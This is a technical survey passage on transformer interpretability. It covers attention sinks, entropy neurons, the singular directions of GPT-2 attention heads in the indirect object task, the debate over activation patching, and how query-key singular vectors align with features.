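An attention sink can also persist without such a long vector. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of each normalisation divisor. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector reaches a length of about 3,600, but in the modified version it stayed between roughly 300 and 500. The share of heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

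### Keeping the last 5%

Cancedda next built filters that keep the bottom band and remove others just above it. Removing bands 15 to 19 (25% of the directions) after layer 12 of Llama 2 13B raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. These bands all have larger gains in the unembedding than the bottom band, so ranking directions by their effect on the output scores would have wrongly removed the bottom band first.

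The increase corresponds to a 31% rise in perplexity, from 11.8 to 15.5. Still, the result suggests that the stream has spare capacity in the middle of the model, and Cancedda proposed using this capacity to compress the weights.

The effect on generated text was easier to see. When a filter after layer 3 removed what lay in the bottom 10% of both the embedding and unembedding matrices, the model continued a prompt about bear-watching flights in Alaska with "The EA, a GS, the E, A". When the filter removed a random 10%, the model repeated one question over and over. When it removed 10% but kept the last band, the model wrote fluent sentences about the weight of grizzly bears. Cancedda suggests that without a sink, heads copy too much from earlier tokens, which would explain the repetition.

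Some later tokens also attract a lot of attention. In the 13B model, from about layer 13, these tokens had more of their length in the dark band than most tokens did, but their vectors were almost at right angles to the first token's. Cancedda could not tell whether they were extra sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found secondary sinks whose vectors point in a similar direction to the first token's. Cancedda selected tokens only by the attention they received, so some may not have been sinks. The dark components of these tokens may have another use, and *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) investigates whether dark components at later tokens are related to how a model uses its context.

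### Neurons that lower confidence

The sink vector disappears before the unembedding is applied. But a vector can also affect the prediction while lying in the unembedding's near-null space, the directions with almost no gain. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that write such vectors in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. These neurons have unusually large output weights despite weight decay, yet they barely change any token's score directly.

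GPT-2 Small has a 768-dimensional residual stream, and the singular values of its unembedding matrix drop sharply to near zero around the 755th. The output weights of the six neurons the researchers studied lie almost entirely in the few directions with near-zero singular values.

The effect comes from the final normalisation. Let x be the rest of the final stream, n what such a neuron adds, and s the standard deviation by which the model divides. With the learned normalisation weights absorbed into W,

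scores = W(x + n)/s ≈ Wx/s

since Wn is close to zero. A longer n makes s larger, so every score shrinks by the same factor. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Adding a component at right angles to x and √3 times as long doubles s. The scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. Stolfo and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out, and such neurons are therefore known as entropy neurons.

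To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss, first with normalisation working as usual and then with s held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements were about the same. For the entropy neurons, the change was much smaller when s was held fixed. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

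These neurons seem to act as a hedge against confident mistakes. When the second half of a text repeats the first, GPT-2 becomes very confident about what comes next. Keeping one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of these predictions by up to 70%. The reduction was up to 20% in natural text with short repeated phrases. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented much larger losses when the model was confidently wrong.

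Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change confidence through a direction that the unembedding does convert into token scores. These neurons raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them too often.

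### Later tests of the mechanism

The models that Baroni and colleagues modified allow a stronger test, because entropy neurons should have no effect without a divisor that responds to the length of the stream. Fixing any of the top three entropy neurons at its average increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the version without normalisation. That version was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. The same neurons became less important in a control model fine-tuned with its normalisation intact, so fine-tuning explains part of their decline. Baroni and colleagues also thought the increase in confidence was too large for these neurons to be the only cause.

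Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In both, they counted 96 of the 4,096 read directions as part of the near-null space. They fixed the entropy neurons at their average values to test whether the models would copy false answers from the prompt more often. Each prompt made a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked the model to complete the same sentence.

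The effect was small in Llama 3 8B, where only 0.5% of answers switched between copying, recalling the fact and doing neither. Among answers that were originally neither, 6.2% became copies, compared with 0.2% in a control where Tighidet and colleagues fixed random neurons instead. But answers that Llama had originally recalled correctly were no more likely to become copies than in the control. The results also depended heavily on the value at which the neurons were fixed. One extreme value changed the category of 99.5% of Llama's answers, but this may reflect how far it pushed the network from its usual state more than what the neurons normally do.

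Instruction training often changes a model's confidence, so Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, checked whether it also changes the entropy neurons. They found that the base and later versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. They concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. Their comparison rules out a large change in the neurons' output weights, but the neurons could still be more or less active after instruction training, which only measurements of their activations would show.

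## Attention heads in GPT-2: which singular directions carry a task

An attention head in GPT-2 Small has 64 singular directions in its output-value matrix and 64 in its query-key matrix, but a given task may need only a few of them. Researchers tested this on a task for which the relevant heads had already been identified, so they could compare the directions they found with an independent account of what each head does. The directions that mattered often did not have the largest gains.

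### A task with known heads

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, because the model has to name the person who receives the drink instead of repeating the person who gives it. GPT-2 Small gets about 80% of such prompts right (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7%). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes, though they acknowledged gaps in the explanation. Three of the classes form a chain:

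- Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, which marks the name as repeated.
- Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, pass on a signal to avoid that name. The signal is mostly about position, such as "don't attend to the first name".
- Name mover heads, mostly in layers 9 and 10, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Researchers label heads by layer and number, both counted from 0, so head 9.9 is a name mover in layer 9.

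### Where one head writes and another reads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these connections in the weights. They started from a composition score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed. If W is the output-value matrix of an earlier head and R is the matrix with which a later head reads the stream, the score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. An inhibition head changes what a name mover looks for, so here R is the transpose of the name mover's query-key matrix. The score is high if the inhibition head's write directions line up with the left singular vectors of that query-key matrix.

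For whole matrices, the score was too noisy to be useful. Heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. A formula from Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows how a narrow path can get lost:

C² = Σₖₗ pₖqₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here pₖ is the kth read direction's share of R's total squared gain, qₗ is the lth write direction's share of W's total squared gain, and θₖₗ is the angle between those two directions. C² is therefore an average over all pairs of directions. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream, random orientations give a C of about 0.036. If each matrix has 64 equal gains, and one write direction matches one read direction exactly while the other pairs are at chance, C rises only to 0.039.

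Merullo and colleagues instead scored each term σuvᵀ of the earlier head's matrix separately. In the example, the matching term scores 0.125, more than three times the chance level. The gain σ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the score depends on the direction in which a term writes and not on how strongly it writes.

In inhibition head 8.6, the term with the third-largest gain scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's terms. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant term each, the second-largest in head 8.10 and the seventh-largest in head 7.9. Duplicate token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads through two terms, its second- and third-largest. But no term stood out in the link between a head that attends to the previous token and an induction head, which continues repeated text.

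Whole-matrix scores may still be useful with better statistics. Wang (2026) compared each score with the exact spread of scores expected from random orientations, and recovered known induction circuits from the strongest links between heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) leaves out the gains and compares only the subspaces. All these methods show which connections the weights allow, but one has to run the model to see which of those connections it uses.

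### Editing the path

Merullo and colleagues measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated name. This inhibition score is 1 if all the attention goes to the correct name and 0 if the two names get the same amount. They then set singular values to zero one at a time. Removing the best-matching term from one inhibition head generally lowered the score by 7–14%, although doing so in head 7.3 had little effect.

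They also tried keeping only one term in each inhibition head. The average score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 with the best-matching terms and to 0.04 with the largest-gain terms, so choosing directions by gain would have lost almost all of the signal.

A strong match in the weights can also be irrelevant to a task. Among earlier heads, head 8.3 had the term that best matched head 9.9's queries, but removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to plausible continuations instead. After "I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to an earlier noun such as "book", compared with about 5% when the verb did not suit the noun.

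In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its best-matching write direction. Negative multiples made head 9.9 avoid the first name and positive ones made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The direction therefore carries a name's position rather than its identity. Random heads and terms with other functions did not have this effect.

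### Recalling items from a list

The same directions also affect how GPT-2 picks an item from a longer list. Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that listed 3 to 20 objects to buy, then repeated all but one in a different order. The model had to supply the missing object and did worse as the lists got longer.

Merullo and colleagues set the directions of three inhibition heads to every combination of values from −100 to 100, in steps of 10. In each region of this three-dimensional space, head 9.9 attended to a particular place in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, which they think helps explain why GPT-2 fails on long lists.

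Setting the directions to values from the right region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model with four. However, the researchers used the position of the correct answer to pick the region, so the edit supplied part of the solution. The result shows that later heads can use such a signal, but GPT-2 would still have to compute the right position itself.

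### Learning which directions matter

Merullo and colleagues began with heads whose roles they knew. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) instead searched all the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small for the directions a task needs.

They first folded each layer's biases into its weight matrix. If we put a 1 in front of the input x, then Wx + b becomes the single product [b W][1; x], and the SVD covers the bias as well. The choice of 1 is arbitrary. Putting a 10 in front of x and dividing b by 10 would leave the layer's output unchanged but could change the singular vectors.

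Each singular direction then gets a mask m between 0 and 1. In the output-value and MLP matrices, the input along read direction v becomes

m(vᵀx) + (1 − m)(vᵀx′)

where x′ comes from a similar prompt with a different answer. In the query-key matrices, the mask simply multiplies the gain, because mixing two prompts there could produce misleading attention scores. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks. It minimises the KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions move from the original ones, plus a penalty on the sum of the masks.

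| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Pronoun: "So David is a really great friend, isn't" | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75% / 77% | 86% |
| Later year: "from the year 1314 to the year 13" | 4.8% | 0.23 | not reported | 33% |

The low exact match for years may partly reflect the task, since any later year is a valid answer.

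Outside the query-key matrices, a direction with a mask of zero stays active but takes its values from the other prompt. Those values still carry everything the two prompts have in common, such as the grammar of the sentence. For names, about 9% of the directions carry most of what distinguishes a prompt from its counterpart, but this does not show that GPT-2 could do the task with the other 91% deleted.

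### What the mask adds to the spectrum

A direction's gain and word list are not enough to tell whether it carries a task. In the pronoun task, the mask for the top output-value direction of head 11.7 ended up near zero, even though that direction has a gain of 22.07 and its word list includes "herself", "her" and "She".

| Top direction of | Gain | Mean input, "he" prompts | Mean input, "she" prompts | Difference in output | Mask |
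|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 11.7 | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.4 | 0.00001 |
| Head 10.9 | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.5 | 1.00 |

Head 11.7 writes about the same amount along this direction whether the answer is "he" or "she". The mean squared output would not have revealed the problem, because it is large on both kinds of prompt. The mask depends on how the output changes with the answer, which neither the singular values nor the average activity measures.

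The model may still use a direction that has a low mask. In the year task, one query-key direction of head 9.1 gave its highest score to the relevant year in 90.9% of prompts, yet its mask was 0.00003. Several other directions in the head also favoured that year, and the penalty tends to push the masks of duplicate directions towards zero.

### Several functions in one head

Head 9.6 is a name mover, but Ahmad and colleagues found different patterns along three of its query-key directions:

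| Direction, by gain | Tokens it favours | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | the first token of the text | 0.53 |
| 7th | names (average score 3.5) over actions such as "went" and "gave" (−4.4) | 0.64 |
| 28th | names, often more strongly at their first mention | 0.97 |

Of the three directions, the one with the smallest gain has the largest mask. Head 9.9 also combines several patterns. Its 16th direction scores the second mention of a name 2.31 lower than the first, which would help the head avoid the repeated name.

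A head's attention score is exactly the sum of these terms, but it is less clear whether each term has a distinct function. Ahmad and colleagues named the terms by looking at which tokens scored highly, and did not report removing the three directions of head 9.6 one by one. Some labels are also too strong. For example, they describe the 20th direction of head 10.0 as favouring the indirect object, but it did so in only 54–59% of cases. They acknowledge that the causal role of each direction remains an open question.

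Later work has built on this view of heads. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats a head as a channel that carries information when two tokens match a pair of query-key singular vectors and activate a read direction of the output-value matrix. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the SVD of query-key matrices to trace circuits for individual prompts.

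### Opening a path the model does not use

Changing an activation along some direction and seeing the expected change in behaviour seems like good evidence that the model uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it may not be. They studied activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs and copy part of an activation from one run into the other. Patching along a unit vector d changes the activation h to

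h + (dᵀh′ − dᵀh)d

where h′ is the activation from the other run.

Their example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so that path is dormant and only h₃ carries the signal to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation for 5 along (1, 1, 0)/√2. This adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. Patching h₃ would have had the same effect on the output, but this patch leaves h₃ unchanged. It takes the difference between the inputs from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and adds part of it to h₂, which is normally inactive. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output.

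An MLP allows many such combinations. GPT-2 Small's MLP output matrix takes in 3,072 numbers and returns 768, so it has at least 2,304 orthogonal read directions with a gain of zero. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method, distributed alignment search, to look for a direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream that would each switch the model's answer by changing which name it treats as repeated.

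| What they patched | Drop in preference for the correct name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its zero-gain part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A drop of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that the next matrix ignores, while the residual-stream direction passed the same test. Patching the whole MLP did not weaken the preference, and Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at that token must pass through it.

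They concede that the MLP might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them. They consider this less likely, partly because the random weights gave the same result.

### Which results are exposed

Removing a singular value is the safest of the edits to GPT-2's heads because it changes nothing if the activations have no component along the corresponding read direction. An effect therefore suggests that the head was using that term, which supports Merullo and colleagues' claim that head 9.9 normally uses the paths they found. The result could still mislead if the removed term had been cancelling another.

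Replacing a head's output is riskier, because the researchers choose the value and may push later layers into unusual behaviour. The direction here was not dormant, since its activation was already positive or negative depending on which name the model had to avoid. Merullo and colleagues also patched natural values between matched prompts, which reduced the preference for the correct name by 97.5% and switched 35% of answers. This result alone doesn't rule out the illusion, because an illusory direction can also have a large effect. The list experiment is the most vulnerable to these problems, because it uses values chosen from a wide grid.

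Ahmad and colleagues' masks are partly protected from this problem. A read direction with a nonzero gain is orthogonal to every direction its matrix maps to zero, so it cannot contain the combination in the three-number example. But part of what it writes could have no effect on later layers, while another part that is normally inactive does affect them. Training also selected the masks by their effect on the output, much as Makelov and colleagues' search did.

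Ahmad and colleagues also tested the pronoun directions by replacing each one's activation with its average for the opposite gender. At normal gain, this switched 83.5% of "he" answers to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" answers to "he". When they multiplied the gains by five, all the "she" answers switched. They made the change after the last layer, so it could not have affected the output through a later head or MLP. The amplified results are still weak evidence that the model normally relies on these directions, because a large enough push towards "he" will produce "he" even if it doesn't.

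### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which some of them developed. They reject the word "illusion" and think such directions reflect how a network spreads information across many numbers. Normal activations vary along directions that have no effect on the next matrix's output, so a direction the model uses may also have a part that has no effect.

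Their main example is h₃ in the three-number network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so Makelov and colleagues' test seems to reject the path the network uses.

This depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to a unit vector, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But then the illusory direction also passes the test, because its remaining part also lies along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects the output, so a network with one output is too simple to show whether the test works.

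Wu and colleagues also objected to measuring the drop in preference, because preference can fall by about half without changing any answers, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. They regarded switching only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything in the MLP. But GPT-2 typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% drop in preference reduces this to about 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one direction even if the answer stays the same.

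The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues found a direction that switched about 70% of answers. When they searched the individual heads of layer 8, they found no direction within a single head that switched any answers, and a direction across heads 8.6 and 8.10 switched fewer than 20%. This fits the modest 7–14% that Merullo and colleagues measured when they removed one term. A single head's direction can redirect the name mover when set to a large value, but at its normal strength it supplies only part of the signal.

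## Query-key matrices: when singular vectors match features

Several singular directions in GPT-2's attention heads each carried one recognisable signal, such as the position of a name. SVD doesn't guarantee this, because singular vectors are always orthogonal and a model's features need not be. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Gabriel Franco, Carson Loughridge and Mark Crovella of Boston University asked when the singular vectors of query-key matrices should match features. They examined a toy model whose features they could see, proved a theorem, and ran an indirect test on two language models.

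Both singular vectors of a query-key matrix are read directions, u for the token doing the attending and v for the token it might attend to. Each pair adds σ(uᵀx_q)(vᵀx_k) to the attention score, and this term is positive when uᵀx_q and vᵀx_k are both positive or both negative. If σ is 2, components of 3 and 1.5 add 9, and so do components of −3 and −1.5. One singular pair can therefore match two pairs of features, one along u and v and the other along −u and −v.

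### A toy model with known features

Comparing singular vectors with features requires knowing the features, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella built a small model with 20 features, each a direction in a 10-dimensional space. They made each token by switching each feature on with a fixed probability, giving each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1, and adding up the results.

The model had to recover the strengths of all the features from the token, which works better when features interfere less with one another. Its attention head also had to reproduce a pattern set by numbers Tᵢⱼ that the researchers chose. If feature i had strength f in the attending token and feature j had strength g in the attended token, the pair added Tᵢⱼfg to the target score. Training adjusted the feature directions and the head's query-key matrix together.

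Without the head, the 20 features formed ten pairs, one for each dimension, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then trained a head to attend whenever one feature was present in the attending token and a second was present in the attended token. The head's query-key matrix had a single large singular value, whose left singular vector lay along the first feature and whose right singular vector lay along the second. These two features also became orthogonal to each other and to the remaining 18, which shared the other eight dimensions.

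The alignment comes from training. To give the features a and b a high score under the matrix Ω, training pulls Ωb towards a, and to keep other scores low, it keeps Ωb away from the other features. It likewise pulls Ωᵀa towards b. Applying Ω and then Ωᵀ to b therefore returns roughly a multiple of b, so b is approximately a right singular vector.

A larger version had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs for the head to match, with targets ranging from 26 down to 7. All 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the gains were in the same order as the targets.

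Pairs with higher targets also aligned earlier, much as the strong modes were learned first in Saxe and colleagues' linear network. In a run with 20 features and four pairs, the left singular vector for the top pair settled around step 1,500 of 10,000. The next pair's vector moved until about step 4,000, and then its matching feature abruptly became orthogonal to the first. The researchers also proved, for a simplified case with two pairs, that a penalty on interference makes the second feature orthogonal to the first whenever this doesn't worsen the head's performance.

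The singular vectors still aligned with the features when the number of features, the size of the head, the number of tokens to choose from, or the balance between the two goals changed. They did not align when each feature was present less than about 4% of the time, because the chosen pairs occurred together too rarely for the head to learn them. Many features of real text are much rarer than that, though language models also train on far more examples.

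Two other properties of the chosen patterns helped the singular vectors match the features. Each pair had a different target, which kept the gains distinct; equal gains would have made the singular vectors arbitrary. Each feature also belonged to only one pair. Suppose instead that a head should attend from a to either b or c, where b and c are orthogonal and equally important. The best matrix is then a multiple of a(b + c)ᵀ, and its right singular vector is (b + c)/√2, which is 45 degrees from both features.

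### The theorem for one pair

The theorem concerns a head that should respond to a single pair and allows the features to point in any directions. Let a₁, a₂, … be the features that can occur in the attending token and b₁, b₂, … those that can occur in the attended token, all of unit length. Define

A = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ + … and B = b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ + …

These matrices record how the features are spread over the space, and the paper refers to them as feature covariances. Ideally, a₁ᵀΩb₁ would equal 1 and every other pair of features would score 0. With more features than dimensions, this is generally impossible. The matrix that comes closest in the least-squares sense satisfies AΩB = a₁b₁ᵀ, so

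Ω = (A⁻¹a₁)(B⁻¹b₁)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, with its left singular vector along A⁻¹a₁ and its right singular vector along B⁻¹b₁. Multiplying by the inverse covariance is a form of whitening, which corrects for directions that many features share. The singular vectors equal the features if A and B are multiples of the identity, which means the features are spread evenly.

Suppose the attending token has two possible features in two dimensions, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then

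A = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

and A⁻¹a₁ is (1, −0.75), or (0.8, −0.6) at unit length. The singular vector is tilted 37 degrees away from the feature it detects. The tilt is useful, because it puts the singular vector at right angles to a₂. A head that read along a₁ itself would get a false signal of 0.6 whenever a₂ was present alone.

Features can be evenly spread without being orthogonal. For example, three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane give A = 1.5I, so the singular vector lies exactly along the chosen feature even though the other two overlap with it.

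If A is known, multiplying by it undoes the tilt. For example, (0.8, −0.6) becomes (0.8, 0), which points along a₁ again. Under the theorem's assumptions, features occur independently and equally often, so the covariance of the tokens is proportional to A. One could therefore make the correction from activations, without knowing the features. In a language model, features occur at very different rates, so the correction would only be approximate.

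The proof establishes less than the informal statement suggests. It assumes that the target attention is computed from a scaled version of the least-squares matrix above, and shows that a head trained on this target must recover that scaled matrix. The loss is lowest only when the head's attention weights equal the target weights. The scores can then differ by at most a constant for each attending token, and the variety of tokens forces the two matrices to be equal. Because the target already includes the whitened form, the theorem doesn't prove that a head trained on the all-or-nothing target would learn it. The toy model was trained on a target based on which features were present, so its results are better evidence on that point.

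### Features as uneven as GPT-2's

How far singular vectors tilt in a real model depends on how unevenly its features are spread. Franco and colleagues measured this by the largest gain of (D/N)A − I, where N is the number of features and D is the number of dimensions. That gain is 0 when the features are evenly spread and 0.6 in the two-feature example.

For GPT-2 Small, the directions found by sparse autoencoders stood in for the features. These autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each layer's 768-dimensional stream had 24,576 directions, and their unevenness ranged from 10 to 55 across layers. A second theorem limits the tilt when features are nearly even, but when both sides are equally uneven, its bound is informative only for unevenness below about 0.11, so it guarantees nothing for GPT-2.

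They tested this range in the toy model instead. They fixed 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretched them along a random direction to an unevenness of up to 50, and trained only the head to match four pairs. Even near the top of the range, the mean cosine similarity between the features and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75 (an angle of about 41 degrees). Multiplying the singular vectors by the feature covariance, as in the example, improved the match considerably.

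The figure of 0.75 is only modestly above chance. Each score is the best match among the head's ten singular vectors, and a random direction in ten dimensions would score about 0.61 on average. The test also stretched the features along only one direction, while a real model's features could be stretched along many.

Rotary position embedding also complicates the analysis because it makes the query-key matrix depend on the distance between tokens. In a version of the toy model with rotary embedding, the singular vectors of the distance-zero matrix still aligned with the features, including one pair whose target score varied with distance. The features whose effect did not depend on position ended up in the slowly rotating parts of the query and key.

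### A prediction for real heads

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, but we can test one consequence of alignment without one. If each singular pair matches one pair of features, and two tokens contain only a few features relevant to a head, then only a few terms of the score should be large. The paper calls this pattern sparse attention decomposition.

Attention depends on how far one score exceeds the others, so the raw score isn't quite the right thing to decompose. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) instead uses relative attention, which is the score for one token minus the average score for the others. If the scores are 6, 2, 1 and 0, the first token's relative attention is 6 − 1 = 5. Relative attention splits into singular terms just as a score does.

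Franco and colleagues measured how concentrated the terms were in two ways. One measure is

S = (mean of |t|)² / (mean of t²)

where t runs over the terms. It equals 1 when all the terms are the same size, and 1/64 when only one of 64 is nonzero. The other is a count of the fewest terms whose sum reaches the full relative attention.

They applied both to Pythia-160M, whose developers saved copies of the model throughout training. The prompt was an indirect object task about Simon and Andrew, and they examined 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task. During training, S fell along a curve much like the toy model's. By the end, one to four terms were typically enough to account for a head's relative attention. In GPT-2 Small, over 128 prompts, the number of terms was also usually small, but it varied with the head's role.

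The count alone is weak evidence, because negative terms lower the total that the positive terms have to reach. If the terms are 4, 3, 3, −3 and −3, the total is 4 and the first term reaches it by itself, although all five are similar in size. S is 0.98 here, which correctly indicates that the terms are not concentrated. When 64 random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero have a positive total, the largest three or so are typically enough to reach it.

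The better evidence comes from a control in which the researchers randomly rotated Pythia's left and right singular vectors, kept the gains the same, and recomputed the terms. After the rotation, S no longer fell. A few large gains therefore can't explain the concentration, which depends on how real tokens line up with the actual singular vectors. However, all the Pythia results come from a single prompt.

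The largest terms often had some of the smallest singular values, which is possible because a term also depends on how far the two tokens extend along its directions. In the toy model, the most important pairs had the largest gains, but all its features had the same range of strengths.

### Tracing circuits with a few terms

Franco and Crovella (2024) had already used this pattern in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* to trace how heads communicate in GPT-2 Small, which they ran on 256 indirect object prompts. Whenever a head gave more than half its attention to one token, they split the attention score into its 64 singular terms and discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. Usually at most 20 terms remained, and often only two or three. This count is as lenient as the previous one, but the same terms also recurred from prompt to prompt, which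 random terms would not do.

| Head | Role | Terms that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | attends to the previous token | mainly one |
| 8.6 | inhibition | about six |
| 9.9 | name mover | a larger but recurring set |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | a broad set |

The duplicate token head is an exception. It has to compare two tokens along many directions at once to detect that they are identical, so one shouldn't expect its singular vectors to represent separate features.

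To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella asked which earlier heads had written along the remaining singular vectors. When they used all 64 terms, many earlier heads seemed to contribute to name mover 9.9, and the ones known to matter did not stand out. Inhibition head 8.6 stood out when they used only the remaining terms. About 52% of the heads on the trace's most frequent links belonged to the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found by patching, and these heads made up 69% of that circuit. Since the known circuit has gaps, the extra heads aren't necessarily errors.

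They then edited the links. Subtracting a head's contribution along the chosen directions generally weakened GPT-2's preference for the correct name, and adding it a second time strengthened the preference. When they made the change only at the receiving head's input, the cosine similarity between the streams before and after the edit was usually above 0.999. Such a small change is unlikely to have made the model behave abnormally, which is a risk with some of the larger edits to the same heads.

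Some singular vectors serve a more general purpose. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella describe "control signals" that produce attention sinks. Some of these signals lie along nearly identical singular vectors in many heads. The signal is in the attended token in GPT-2 and in the attending token in Gemma-2 2B.

### Naming the signals

If a singular vector matches a feature, we should be able to describe what activates it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* tested this with a refined version of the tracing method. The refined version pairs every earlier component with every singular direction of a head and keeps the combinations that cause the head to attend. Most of the resulting signals used a single singular direction.

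For each signal, a language model read the passages that activated it most and proposed a short description. A language-model judge then saw strongly activating passages mixed with random ones and decided which fitted the description.

| Model | Median accuracy of the judge | Signals that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 70% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 65% | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 60% | 31% |

Published descriptions of sparse autoencoder directions have a median accuracy of 76%. A signal passed if the judge accepted strongly activating passages more often than random ones by a statistically significant margin. Even a vague description could pass this test. The share of signals that passed was lowest in Gemma, the largest of the three models, so results from GPT-2 may not hold for larger models.

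Some of the descriptions do fit other evidence. In prompts where the correct name comes second, four heads marked that name with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attended to it. By editing singular directions, Merullo and colleagues had found that the signal to head 9.9 encoded a name's position.

### Pairs of image features

In a vision transformer, the tokens are patches of an image, so one can see what a query-key pair matches by highlighting the patches that extend along u and those that extend along v. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, studied 16 such models. In DINO, a model trained without labels, Pan and colleagues found these pairs, among others:

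| Layer, head and rank | Attending patches | Attended patches |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, head 4, 1st | an animal's face | eyes, nose and mouth |
| Layer 7, head 2, 3rd | lower part of a car | upper part and wheels |
| Layer 8, head 9, 2nd | a fish or other object in someone's hand | the person |
| Layer 10, head 9, 1st | a kettle | its background |

A list for one vector would have missed these relationships. However, the researchers chose the eight images with the largest product for each pair, so the examples show each pair's strongest matches, which may not be typical.

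Both vectors of a pair lie in the same space, so they can be compared by cosine similarity. A similarity near 1 means the head attends to patches like the attending one, and a similarity near 0 means it attends to something different. The average similarity over pairs, weighted by gain, was high in early layers and generally fell with depth. Early layers seem to group similar patches, while later ones bring in context.

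Embeddings in these models tend to point in similar directions, which raises the measured similarity between them. When Pan and colleagues used this general similarity as a baseline, the trend remained, but the preference for similar patches was weaker. They also checked the trend without SVD on 2,001 photographs, each showing several similar objects and one different one. In most models, patches in early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object, and attention to the background and to different objects increased with depth.

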